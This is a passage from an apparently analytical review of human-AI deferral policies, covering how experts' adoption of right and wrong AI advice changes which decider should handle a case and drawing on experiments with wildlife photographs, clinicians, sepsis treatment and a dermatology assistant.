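Some models of advice describe the human with a single such number. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023) uses an "adherence level", the probability that the human takes the advice, and argues that advice designed for people who always comply may not be best for people who don't. Applying a single level to every disagreement means setting u = v. A model with u = v can represent the problem with the cost threshold, but not a reversal in which the better decider changes even though asking is free.

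An expert with equal reliance in this sense (u = v) can still outperform the model, because their own knowledge determines when they disagree with it. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that a person who follows right and wrong recommendations at the same overall rate can't be expected to outperform the model, but u and v can be equal when those overall rates differ. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the expert and the model are both right on 70% of cases, only the model is right on 10%, and only the expert is right on 14%. With s at 50%, the expert ends up agreeing with 94% of the right recommendations and 65% of the wrong ones, and is right 82% of the time against the model's 80%. Overall rates of agreement with right and wrong advice therefore can't be substituted for u and v.

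### When the policy picks the wrong decider

When u and v differ, the routing can be wrong in either direction, even at zero cost. Both examples below are invented. In each, the model and the unaided expert are right together on 70% of cases.

| | Wrong deferral | Wrong automation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model right (A) | 10% | 14% |
| Only the expert right (B) | 14% | 10% |
| Right advice adopted (u) | 20% | 60% |
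| Wrong advice adopted (v) | 50% | 20% |
| Unaided expert accuracy | 84% | 80% |
| Model accuracy | 80% | 84% |
| Advised expert accuracy | 79% | 86.4% |
| Choice of the fitted policy | Expert | Model |
| Better choice with advice on display | Model | Expert |

In the wrong deferral, the advice leads the expert to correct 2 answers in every 100 and to change 7 from right to wrong. The policy defers these cases based on the unaided expert's accuracy of 84%, which is four points above the model's 80%. With the advice displayed, the expert's accuracy falls to 79%, below what either the expert or the model would have achieved alone. Handing the cases to the model would recover only one of the five lost points, so the choice of decider accounts for only that one. The other four are lost because the expert saw the prediction.

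Where the policy wrongly automates, advice would lead the expert to change 8.4 answers in every 100 from wrong to right and 2 from right to wrong. The expert would then outperform the model by 2.4 points, but the policy never defers to them.

The wrong automation is harder to notice than the other mistake. A hospital that checks its deferred cases against later diagnoses would find its experts' accuracy five points below the forecast. On the wrongly automated cases, the policy forecasts 84% accuracy and the model achieves it, so a check would find no shortfall. Often the model isn't checked at all. In the setting of *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), where a system passes some of a language model's answers to human reviewers, the system gets no feedback on whether the answers it accepts without review were right. Reviewing those answers would show how accurate the model is, but detecting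 the mistake also requires knowing how accurate an advised expert would have been.

Two ratios separate the possible outcomes. The advised expert outperforms the model when

B / A > (1 − u) / (1 − v)

and outperforms their own unaided work when

B / A < u / v

If u is larger than v, both conditions hold over a range of B/A, and in that range the advised expert is better than either alone. In the example of wrong automation, the range is 0.5 to 3, and B/A is 0.71. If u is smaller than v, the advised expert is worse than both over a range of B/A. In the example of wrong deferral, that range is 0.4 to 1.6, and B/A is 1.4. If u and v are equal, both thresholds are 1, and the advised expert always falls between the two.

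Amin and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean that the assisted human outperforms both the unaided human and the model alone. They conclude that if people don't get better at using advice, a sufficiently good model should eventually decide alone. The ratios support this conclusion. As a model improves, B shrinks and A tends to grow, so B/A eventually falls below (1 − u)/(1 − v) unless the expert adopts every piece of correct advice.

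### Why deferred cases are the most exposed

A deferral policy defers cases on which the model is weaker than the expert, so B is larger than A for every kind of case it defers. Advice improves the expert's accuracy on these cases only if u/v is larger than B/A. Experts who adopt right and wrong advice equally often therefore become less accurate on all of them. Where B is three times A, advice helps only experts who are more than three times as likely to adopt right advice as wrong advice.

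In the radiology service, if the radiologist saw advice on every film and adopted half of the advice that contradicted their own reading, their accuracy would rise from 95% to 96% on the clear films, fall from 90% to 85% on the faint shadows and fall from 86% to 85.5% on the poorly exposed films. The average loss would be about 0.7 points over all films but 5 points on the films that the policy defers. An experiment that shows advice on a representative sample of cases can therefore find a small effect, or even a benefit, without revealing much about what will happen after deferral.

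*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) provides real figures for a similar calculation. Its participants received advice that was right on 75% of trials. Between two of the displays, the share of right advice they followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, and the share of wrong advice they followed rose from 56.2% to 64.6%. The display changed how often people followed the advice, but hardly changed how well they told right from wrong. Following the advice more often raises accuracy when the model is right on 75% of cases. If overruling wrong advice always leads to the right answer, and people respond in the same way to a weaker model, the same change of display would reduce accuracy once the model was right on fewer than about 47% of cases. A deferral policy could easily send experts a set of cases on which the model is right that rarely.

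Joint training can make matters worse, because the model's accuracy matters less to the training loss where the expert is strong. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate the benefits of joint training with two groups of cases. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly, and a linear model can't separate the classes in both groups at once, so the best arrangement is to fit the model to the smaller group and defer the larger one. This works very well if the expert never sees the model's output. If they do see it, A is zero on the deferred group, because there are no errors to correct, and any wrong advice they adopt turns a right answer into a wrong one. Mozannar and Sontag's training loss also has an optional weight that can make the model concentrate on examples the expert gets wrong. Lowering this weight would tend to increase B on the deferred cases, and with it the number of right answers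 that advice can spoil.

Experts may resist some of the model's wrong advice. The model's errors on deferred cases may be obvious to someone who knows the field, and an expert who sees a low confidence score or a notice of deferral may discount the prediction. Either would lower v. An expert who discounts every prediction also lowers u, but on deferred cases this is usually a net gain, because there are more right answers to protect than wrong ones to correct.

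### Why better training on the same answers does not help

The records used for fitting contain the case, the true label and the expert's unaided answer. These records and the model's predictions determine A and B, but two experts with the same A and B can have different values of u and v. Their records would look alike, so any training method would produce the same policy for both.

The training loss's guarantee covers only experts who work as those in the data did, so the loss is not at fault. In the example of wrong deferral, if the most probable label has a probability of 80% on every case, a policy trained with Mozannar and Sontag's loss on the unaided answers assigns a share of 0.457 to deferral and 0.435 to the label, so it defers. Trained on answers that the same expert gave with the advice displayed, the policy would assign 0.441 to deferral and 0.447 to the label, and would correctly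 leave the cases to the model.

More unaided answers can even make the result worse. In the same example, the expert's unaided advantage is four points, but deferring is the wrong decision. With 100 records, a policy that simply counts errors would defer these cases only about four times in five, because chance variation sometimes hides the advantage. With 1,000 records, it would defer them more than 99 times in 100.

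### Ranking cases and experts when time is short

Many organisations don't set a cost of asking. They have enough expert time for a fixed number of cases and want to send the ones that will gain the most, so they need to rank the cases correctly. Equal reliance at the same rate across all cases multiplies every unaided advantage by 1 − s. This leaves the ranking unchanged, but the organisation overestimates the gain from another hour of expert time.

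If experts rely on advice more for some kinds of cases than others, displaying it can change which cases benefit most from being deferred to them. Suppose a radiologist has time for one of two batches of 100 films. On the first, their unaided accuracy is 10 points higher than the model's, but the images are confusing and they adopt 70% of the advice that contradicts them. On the second, their unaided advantage is 6 points and they adopt only 20% of such advice. Sending them the first batch, where their unaided advantage is larger, would gain 3 correct answers over the model, while sending them the second would gain 4.8.

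Giacchetta and colleagues, whose policy controls only disclosure, analyse a similar ranking problem. With a limited budget, the best policy discloses on the cases with the highest value of information and never where the value is negative. A policy that gets the order or the sign wrong can disclose where it does harm, and so do worse than a policy that never discloses. They prove that if a policy discloses on 25% of cases, has no minimum threshold above zero and estimates the value of information with a root-mean-square error of 4 points, the error rate can be at most 2 points higher than with no disclosure. A deferral policy fitted on unaided answers makes the same kind of mistake when it treats the value of information as zero everywhere.

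Advice can also change which expert is more accurate. Suppose the model is right on 82% of cases and two doctors are available. The first is right 88% of the time unaided, with A = 6% and B = 12%, and adopts 20% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice. Their advised accuracy is 83.2%. The second is right 84% of the time unaided, with A = 10% and B = 12%, but adopts 60% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, and reaches 87.6%. Montreuil and colleagues prove more generally that when a policy can choose both an expert and the information that expert receives, the expert with the higher unaided cost becomes the best choice if the advice helps them enough to close the gap and cover the cost of the advice. Such differences are plausible among real experts, since the AI's effect varied widely among the radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied.

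### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

So far, every error has counted the same. Mozannar and Sontag's general set-up allows the penalty for deferral to depend on the true label and the expert's answer, so missing a cancer can carry a larger penalty than recalling a healthy patient. A policy with unequal penalties needs separate values of A, B, u and v for patients with and without the disease.

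The adoption rates are likely to differ between the two groups, because they depend on whether the advice is an all-clear or an alarm. If the model misses a cancer that the expert would have caught, its wrong advice is an all-clear. If it correctly clears a patient whom the expert would have recalled, its right advice is also an all-clear. An expert who trusts all-clears more than alarms will therefore have a high v on patients with the disease and a high u on patients without it.

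Suppose a miss counts five times as much as a false alarm and that, when the AI contradicts the expert, the expert adopts 80% of its all-clears and 20% of its alarms. The table gives invented numbers per 1,000 films.

| | Only the model right | Only the expert right | Corrected with advice | Spoiled with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 10 | 30 | 2 | 24 |
| Disease absent | 60 | 20 | 48 | 4 |

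Without advice, the expert makes 20 more errors than the model but catches more disease, so their total loss is 60 units lower (counting a false alarm as one unit). With advice, the expert misses 22 more cases of disease than before and raises 44 fewer false alarms. They now make 2 fewer errors than the model, but their loss is 6 units higher, so the advice has reversed the ranking of expert and model on both accuracy and loss.

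The pattern is plausible. In Taib and colleagues' mammography experiment, misses and false alarms also moved in opposite directions, though a preference for all-clears doesn't fully explain the result. Giacchetta and colleagues argue more generally that disclosure changes people's errors differently for each class, and that a single error probability hides these differences. Pooling the classes also undermines the reassuring result for equal reliance. If an expert has u = v within each class, but the shared value differs between classes, u and v will generally differ once a policy pools the classes, and the routing can go wrong even when all errors count equally.

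### When the policy changes the expert

All these calculations treat A, B, u and v as fixed while the policy changes. In practice, the policy determines which cases experts see and when they see advice, and both can change how experts answer.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found such an effect without showing participants any predictions. They first checked which cases deferral policies select, using a set of chest X-rays in which about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. Three standard methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs when they deferred about 10% of all cases. The researchers then recruited people online to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth, and kept 226 participants for the analysis. The share of smooth images was 90% for some participants, 50% for others and 10% for the rest.

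People did worse on whichever class was more common. They classified 62% of the smooth galaxies correctly when most of the images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 79% when few were. Overall accuracy was lower in the two skewed sets (65% and 66%) than in the balanced one (75%) because most of the images in a skewed set belonged to the class people did worse on. All the images came from the same pools, so differences between the images don't explain the gap.

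Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the skewed sets, participants who switched answers after a long run were more often wrong, which fits this explanation, although the analysis was exploratory. Trained experts who know how skewed their cases are might not react the same way. Still, the ten-point difference is larger than the margins on which many routing decisions depend. It also affects the unaided error rate, so hiding the prediction from experts doesn't necessarily restore the error rate measured in the training data.

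The policy can also change how willing people are to take advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions with help from an AI. One group received advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and withheld advice on two of the early decisions, chosen at random. On the last two decisions, both groups received advice under identical rules. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, acceptance of this advice was 38.2% in the group that always received advice and 53.3% in the other. Among everyone else, it was 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

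The advice was equally accurate in both groups, so the rule for when it appeared, together with the explanation of that rule, changed how people responded. The experiment suggests that adoption rates measured under one policy may not hold under the next, and that they may rise for some people and fall for others. It doesn't measure u and v, because the AI never gave wrong advice and sometimes recommended one good option to a person who had already chosen another.

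A more accurate model can have a similar effect. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Dunning and colleagues in which people relied too much on a highly accurate AI and too little on a weaker one. Amin and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Bansal and colleagues that updating a model to make it more accurate can reduce team performance, because people rely on the model too much.

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) describes how this makes training difficult. People act on a mental model of the AI and have to update it whenever the AI's policy changes, so the quantity the developer is trying to minimise changes with every attempt. People's answers also depend on how advice is presented, which Gao and colleagues compare to *performative prediction*, where acting on a prediction changes the data it was about.

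Repeated refitting may then never settle on one policy. Suppose a policy defers two groups of films to the expert. The model is right on 80% of the first group, which is the one from the example of wrong deferral, and on only 55% of the second. While the expert sees both groups, the advice looks fairly reliable, and on the first group they adopt 20% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice. Their accuracy there is 79%, below the model's 80%, so the developer refits the policy and gives that group to the model. The expert now sees only the second group, where the model does badly, and becomes sceptical. When the developer tests them on a few films from the first group, they adopt only 10% of the advice that contradicts them, right or wrong, and are correct 83.6% of the time. The developer refits again and returns the first group to the expert, who regains trust in the advice and falls back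 to 79%.

Each refit uses accurate, current error rates, but those rates describe expert performance under the policy that the developer is about to replace. Giacchetta and colleagues assume that a person's decision on a case depends only on what the policy discloses for that case, which rules out this kind of carry-over. Without that assumption, the developer has to compare policies by running each one long enough for the experts to adapt to it.

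## Experiments on deferred cases with the prediction shown or hidden

Two experiments come close to measuring how people perform on the cases a policy sends them. Bondi and colleagues compared all four displays on photographs that a deferral policy had selected. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) showed clinicians a model's predictions, most of which were wrong, or hid them behind a notice. In both experiments, people did worse when they saw the prediction. Hiding it only partly restored the unaided error rate, and newer experiments suggest that doing so can withhold useful advice.

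### Four displays on wildlife photographs

The photographs came from Snapshot Serengeti, a project whose volunteers label pictures from motion-triggered cameras. About seven in ten pictures are empty because heat or wind set off the camera, and Bondi and colleagues built a system to filter these out. A group of AI models gives each photograph a score from 0 to 1, and the policy defers when the score lies between two thresholds. The researchers chose the thresholds by calculating the human-AI team's accuracy at different settings, using labels that volunteers had already given without AI advice. On those labels, a single volunteer was right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%, while a perfect choice between the two would have reached 99.4%.

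The chosen policy defers about 1% of photographs, which would cut human reviewing from about 302 hours a month to 3. In the test set, it deferred 1,297 of roughly 150,000 photographs. The model was right on 57.7% of these, compared with 97.8% of the rest.

The researchers picked 80 deferred photographs, with equal numbers of correct detections, false alarms, correct all-clears and misses, so the model was right on half. They recruited 198 people online, who first practised on ten examples with help from the AI, which was right on nine. Each person then judged all 80 photographs, 20 under each display. The researchers did not tell them that the model had deferred every photograph, so those shown without a deferral notice looked like ordinary cases.

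| Display | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| Notice of deferral | 61.9% |
| Prediction | about 56.5% |
| Notice and prediction | about 59% |

The paper states the top two figures, and the other two follow from its averages over pairs of displays. On average, the notice raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%, and the prediction lowered it from 60.2% to 57.8%. Both differences were statistically significant. The researchers found no sign that the notice's effect on overall accuracy depended on whether the prediction was also shown. Displaying both would have led to about the same accuracy as displaying neither.

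A gain of 3.5 points from the notice alone is large for such a small change to the screen. But the policy in this system defers fewer than one photograph in a hundred, so team accuracy would rise by only about 0.03 points. A hospital that deferred a third of its films would gain more than one point from the same improvement.

### Why the prediction did harm

Where the model was wrong, showing the prediction alone cut accuracy by 8.7 points, from 50.6% to 41.9%, which is below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Where the model was right, showing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points. These figures provide little support for the conclusion that people are more easily swayed by bad advice than by good advice.

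Bondi and colleagues don't report the adoption rates u and v, but their results allow a rough estimate. If unaided accuracy was 58.4% overall and 50.6% where the model was wrong, it must have been about 66.2% where the model was right. Where the model was right, showing the prediction could correct only the remaining 33.8% of answers. It raised accuracy by 5.1 points, so u is about 0.15. Where the model was wrong, showing the prediction could spoil the 50.6% of answers that were correct unaided. It lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, so v is about 0.17. These are net rates, because a few people may have moved away from the prediction.

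The two rates are too close to tell which is higher. The paper also reports how often unaided people agreed with the model, averaged by photograph. Those averages imply starting accuracies of about 70% and 55%, which would make u 0.17 and v 0.16.

Most of the harm arose because people were often right beforehand, which left more right answers for wrong predictions to spoil than wrong answers for right predictions to correct. If u and v had both been 0.16, showing the prediction would still have lowered accuracy by about 1.3 points, compared with the 1.8 points that the estimates above imply. Bondi and colleagues give a similar explanation. People already agreed with the model on 69.6% of the judgements where it was right and 44.9% of those where it was wrong, so there was more room for wrong predictions to change their minds.

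The balanced selection of photographs also exaggerated the harm. The model was right on 50% of the selected photographs, but it is right on 57.7% of those the policy naturally defers. Reweighting the results to match that rate reduces the loss in accuracy from 1.8 points to about 0.7. If the model had been right on more than about 63% of the photographs, showing its prediction would have improved accuracy.

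The same reweighting suggests that the policy was still right to defer to people. On naturally deferred photographs, unaided participants would be right about 59.6% of the time and participants who saw the prediction about 58.9%, both slightly above the model's 57.7%. These margins are small enough that, with a penalty of 0.015 for asking a person, deferring would be worthwhile only if the person worked unaided.

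People followed the prediction mainly when they were unsure. Seeing it raised their agreement with the model by about 12 percentage points when their confidence was low and 5 points when it was high. Relying on advice when unsure is normally sensible, but a deferral policy tends to select cases on which the model is unsure too. Displaying the notice next to the prediction seems to have helped. On photographs that the model got wrong, accuracy stayed near 50% when people saw both, whereas it fell to 41.9% with the prediction alone. People apparently took the notice as a reason to discount the prediction, which lowers v.

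### Clinicians with the wrong predictions hidden

Jabbour and colleagues tested 259 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from nine US states. Each read nine write-ups of real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, including the chest X-ray and laboratory results. A patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and COPD (a chronic lung disease), so participants judged separately how likely each condition was to be contributing. They also chose treatments. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to determine the correct diagnoses.

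The AI combined one model trained on chest X-rays with another trained on health records. It made 135 predictions about 45 patients, and 75% of the predictions were right. Always choosing the more common answer would have been right 68% of the time. The researchers picked out 28 predictions by hand rather than fitting a deferral policy, and only 10% of those were right. The AI was right on 91% of the other 107.

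Every clinician saw three patients without AI and then six with it. A random 125 clinicians saw all the predictions. For the other 134, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the 28 mostly wrong predictions, while the rest stayed visible. These clinicians first had to show they understood that the message meant the model might or might not have predicted the condition, and that they should judge for themselves.

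The table gives the latest version's results for the 28 hand-picked predictions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from working without AI.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden, with a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses correct | 63% | 53%* | 62% |
| Absent conditions diagnosed | 28% | 44%* | 21% |
| Present conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Treatment decisions correct | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
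| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55%* | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |

The first version of the paper reported the same pattern, with diagnostic accuracy at 66%, 56% and 64%. Showing the predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by ten points, and hiding them recovered nine of those. Treatment accuracy fell by twelve points when the predictions were shown, and hiding them recovered only five. The remaining seven-point gap in treatment accuracy could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was significant. Roughly half of these decisions called for treatment, so the rise amounts to five or six more missed treatments per 100 decisions. The rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not significant.

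Hiding the predictions was still probably better than showing them. Clinicians missed about as many treatments either way, but gave fewer unneeded ones when the predictions were hidden. The researchers tested each display only against no AI, not against the other, so their results don't establish how certain this advantage is.

The design has some weaknesses as a test of the unaided error rate. The patients without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness may account for part of the difference. No group had predictions hidden without a message, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the notice from the effect of seeing only some of the predictions. The cases were also written descriptions in an online survey, so nobody's health depended on the answers.

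Clinicians with less training appeared to be more affected. Among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, diagnostic accuracy fell from 68% to 45% when they saw the predictions, and was 59% when the predictions were hidden. Physicians' accuracy fell from 64% to 58% when they saw the predictions, and was 62% when the predictions were hidden. The researchers didn't test these differences because the groups were too small. If the differences are real, a policy that uses one correction for all its experts would be wrong for many of them.

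### Why the notice helped in one experiment and not in the other

Bondi and colleagues suspect that people who saw the notice realised the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but they couldn't check because they didn't record how long people took. Jabbour and colleagues also found that clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale, versus 1.17 without AI). They suggest that this led clinicians to deliberate more, and cite research linking slower, more analytic thinking to more diagnostic errors. Extra effort can't easily explain both the improvement in Bondi's experiment and the increase in missed treatments in Jabbour's.

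Their other two explanations fit the missed treatments better. Clinicians may have taken the notice to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had passed the comprehension check. Or the visible predictions may have drawn attention away from the condition whose prediction was hidden. For example, if the AI gives pneumonia a high score and defers on heart failure, the clinician may attribute the patient's shortness of breath to pneumonia and look less hard for a second cause. The wildlife experiment had only one question per photograph, so no other prediction could draw attention away.

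The results may also differ less than they seem to. Bondi and colleagues report overall accuracy for each display, without separating missed animals from false alarms. Half of their photographs contained animals, so if the notice made people miss more animals but raise fewer false alarms, the two changes could have partly cancelled out in the overall accuracy. Something similar happened with the clinicians' diagnoses, where accuracy barely changed while misses and false alarms moved in opposite directions. The notice in the wildlife experiment could therefore have both raised accuracy and shifted the balance of errors.

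In many real workflows, experts can't avoid knowing that a case was deferred, because the model decides the easy cases and they see only the rest. The wildlife experiment could include a display with no information from the model only because participants didn't know that all the photographs were deferred. The closest equivalent in practice would be to mix deferred cases with ordinary ones, which would take up more of the experts' time.

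### The mix of deferred cases

The mix of deferred cases can also affect the accuracy of an expert who never sees a prediction. Pesenti and colleagues told participants that an AI had deferred every galaxy image to them, and found that people did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was more common. The odds of classifying a smooth galaxy correctly were 2.2 times higher in the balanced set than in the set of mostly smooth galaxies. For non-smooth galaxies, the odds were 1.9 times higher in the balanced set than in the set of mostly non-smooth galaxies.

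People also did somewhat better on the rarer kind, although for smooth galaxies this difference could be due to chance. If both kinds were weighted equally, the skewed sets would have shown no significant loss of accuracy. Accuracy didn't change during the task, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the lower overall accuracy in those sets.

Deferral policies can easily produce sets this skewed. When Pesenti and colleagues made one class scarce in the training data for a hate speech classifier, its share of the deferred posts rose from about half to about 90% under all three methods they tried. Two of the methods behaved the same way on galaxies. Under the third, which compares separate confidence estimates for the model and the human, the scarce class's share rose less, from 46% to 67%.

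Deferral can also make the mix less skewed. On the chest X-rays, the policies deferred collapsed lungs disproportionately often. If collapsed lungs are as rare among the test images as in the training data (about 3%), they would make up roughly 12% to 15% of the deferred images, which is still lopsided but less so than the full stream. If radiologists respond to the mix as the galaxy participants did, they might do better on healthy lungs after deferral than before.

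They might also do the opposite. Experiments on visual search, including some with airport screeners and mammogram readers, have found that people miss rare targets more often than common ones. A radiologist with that tendency would miss fewer collapsed lungs if deferral made them more common. In either case, an error rate measured on the full stream would not apply to the deferred cases. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that deferred cases may be unevenly mixed, but they didn't test whether this helps.

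### What hiding the prediction gives up

The clinicians lost little useful advice when the researchers hid the predictions, because the researchers had picked ones that were almost all wrong. No real policy can pick out errors so precisely. If developers could identify a group of yes-or-no predictions of which only 10% were right, they could reverse them and be right on 90% of them. The policy in the wildlife experiment had to rely on the model's own scores, and the model was right on most of the deferred cases.

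In Jabbour and colleagues' study, the 107 predictions that were mostly right significantly raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, from 80% without AI to 86%, and their treatment accuracy, from 76% to 81%. Showing predictions therefore raised diagnostic accuracy by six points where the model was right 91% of the time and lowered it by ten points where the model was right 10% of the time. In a mixture of the two groups, the gain and loss would cancel out when the model was right on about 61% of predictions. This is close to the 63% from the wildlife experiment, but the agreement is partly luck, because the tasks were very different and the estimates are uncertain. Neither figure can serve as a general rule for when to hide a prediction.

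The clinicians were fairly good at telling right advice from wrong. If their errors were independent of the model's within each group of predictions, the results imply that they adopted right advice about 40% of the time and wrong advice about 20% of the time. Seeing the advice still lowered their accuracy by ten points on the hand-picked predictions, because hardly any of that advice was right. With a more typical set of deferred cases, the same clinicians might have benefited from seeing the advice.

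Hiding some predictions could also change how people treat those that remain. Wolczynski and colleagues tested a financial adviser that sometimes withheld its advice, and found that this made self-rated experts more willing to accept advice later. Their explanation is that people who trust their own judgement find it tiring to weigh up every recommendation, and an occasional gap gives them a rest. The clinicians showed no sign that hiding bad predictions weakened their use of good ones. On the 107 mostly right predictions, treatment accuracy was 83% in the group with hidden predictions and 81% in the group that saw everything.

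### Weak advice that did no harm

The best evidence against always hiding predictions on difficult cases comes from intensive care. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied an AI that recommends how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give patients with sepsis. In the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations scored better overall than the doctors' decisions. This advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, so a deferral policy would tend to send those cases to a doctor.

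The researchers gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six written cases of this complex kind. For each case, a panel of five specialists had already rated every treatment the physicians could choose. All but one of a physician's cases came with AI advice, in one of three formats.

| What the physician saw | Optimal treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
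| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The nine-point gain from a single recommendation falls just short of statistical significance, so the safest conclusion is that advice much worse than the physicians' own judgement didn't detectably harm them. This is still surprising, because physicians chose the exact treatment recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% when they hadn't seen it, and the increase wasn't significantly larger for good recommendations than for poor ones. If this shift towards the recommended treatment had been the only effect, their accuracy would have been about 44% according to the formula for equal reliance.

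The physicians avoided the loss by modifying the advice. When the recommendation was poor, they more often chose a neighbouring treatment, with slightly more or less fluid or medication (38.8%, compared with 25.5% unaided, though this rise could be due to chance). These neighbouring choices were far more often optimal than choices further away. A few physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient. The rates u and v leave out such adjustments, which are impossible when the only options are "animal" and "no animal". Results from yes-or-no tasks may therefore overstate the harm of showing predictions in decisions with more options.

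Showing physicians several options or options to avoid was meant to leave more room for their own judgement, but neither format worked better than recommending one treatment. Physicians who saw options to avoid did significantly worse than those who saw one recommendation, and some who saw several options were frustrated by conflicting suggestions. Vaguer advice is therefore not a reliable compromise between showing a prediction and hiding it.

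### Experiments with language models

The AI in the wildlife and respiratory experiments was weak by current standards, and the sepsis system was a specialised model built on hospital records. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a more modern assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers questions with citations. First, 46 physicians working in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the assistant's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

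The assistant ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model. The researchers also tested five models without physicians, and GPT-5 was the most accurate, so even this experiment doesn't show what physicians would do with the best AI available. But it does give direct estimates of u and v.

| | Right advice adopted (u) | Wrong advice adopted (v) | u / v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs (rough estimate) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.9 |
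| Dermatology, all answers | 0.64 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| Dermatology, a source seemed to support the answer | 0.77 | 0.65 | 1.2 |
| Dermatology, no source seemed to support it | 0.34 | 0.08 | 4.3 |

Advice improves accuracy when the cases that only the expert gets right number fewer than u/v times those that only the model gets right. On these dermatology questions, only the physician was right in 48 cases and only the assistant in 171, so the advice was bound to help. Deferred cases are less favourable, and on the 80 wildlife photographs the cases that only the participants got right outnumbered those that only the model got right by about 1.5 to 1. The participants' u/v was 0.9, so showing them the prediction lowered their accuracy by 1.8 points. If they had been as discerning as the dermatologists, whose u/v was 1.8, it would have raised their accuracy by about 1.9 points.

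If a policy always hid the prediction from experts like these, their error rate would be closer to the unaided rate that the policy was fitted on, but the team would lose the improvement that the advice could have brought.

The dermatologists may be less discerning on deferred cases, though. Chanda and colleagues didn't use a deferral policy, and the value of v rests on only 48 answers, from physicians who had committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Above all, the physicians' judgement depended heavily on the sources. They abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a wrong answer seemed to have support, and in 2 of 25 when it didn't. If the difficult questions are also the ones on which the assistant finds plausible but misleading sources, v will be higher after deferral.

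A stronger model also changes how much there is to gain from deferring. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs, but notes that the combination was not clearly better than the AI alone. With a model that good, fewer cases are worth deferring, and in those that are, the physician has knowledge the model lacks. Advice on these cases could introduce more errors than it corrects, so hiding it could become more worthwhile even as the model improves. Whether it does depends on the case, which is why Giacchetta and colleagues train their policy to predict where disclosure will help.

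## What data reveal the error rate of an advised expert

To predict where advice will help, a developer needs answers from experts who have seen the advice. These are scarce, but unaided answers are plentiful, so it makes sense to start with how much a developer can learn from the unaided ones.

### How far unaided answers go

Suppose that for each case a developer has the true label, the model's prediction and an expert's unaided answer. This is enough to calculate A (the share of cases only the model gets right), B (the share only the expert gets right) and the share both get right. If advice changes an answer only when the expert adopts it, the worst possible expert adopts all the wrong advice that contradicts them and none of the right advice. That expert is correct only on cases that both got right. The best possible expert does the reverse, and is correct wherever at least one of the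 two was. So

share both get right ≤ advised accuracy ≤ share at least one gets right

In the earlier example of wrong deferral, the model and the unaided expert are both right on 70% of cases, A is 10% and B is 14%. Advised accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 70% to 94%. The model's accuracy, here 80%, always falls within this range because it is A above the bottom and B below the top. If there is no penalty for asking the expert, unaided data can determine whether to defer only when A or B is zero. Even the worst possible advised expert is as accurate as the model when A is zero, and even the best possible one is no more accurate when B is zero.

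With a penalty for asking, the developer can decide a few more cases without any human answers. The advised expert's advantage over the model can't exceed B, and B can't exceed the model's error rate. If the penalty is 0.02, as in the radiology service, any kind of film on which the model errs less than 2% of the time should therefore stay with the model, whatever the display. But unaided data can never prove that an advised expert is worth asking when asking carries a penalty.

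The range widens if the developer knows only the two accuracies and not how the errors overlap. An expert who is right on 84% of cases and a model that is right on 80% might both be right on as few as 64%, so advised accuracy could be anywhere from 64% to 100%. Advice that also changes how the expert searches can push accuracy outside that range.

### Collecting advised answers

The simplest experiment gives the same cases to different people, some with the advice and some without. Giacchetta and colleagues used such data for emails that might be fraudulent. The researchers who collected it had 300 people judge 20 emails each from a pool of 1,000, and randomly chose who would see a model's prediction. If the groups were equal in size, each email received about three unaided and three advised judgements. No one judges a case twice, so memory can't affect the results. The experiment doesn't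 show who would have changed their mind, so it gives only net adoption rates, like those estimated earlier for the wildlife photographs. This matters little for routing, because the policy needs only the advised error rate.

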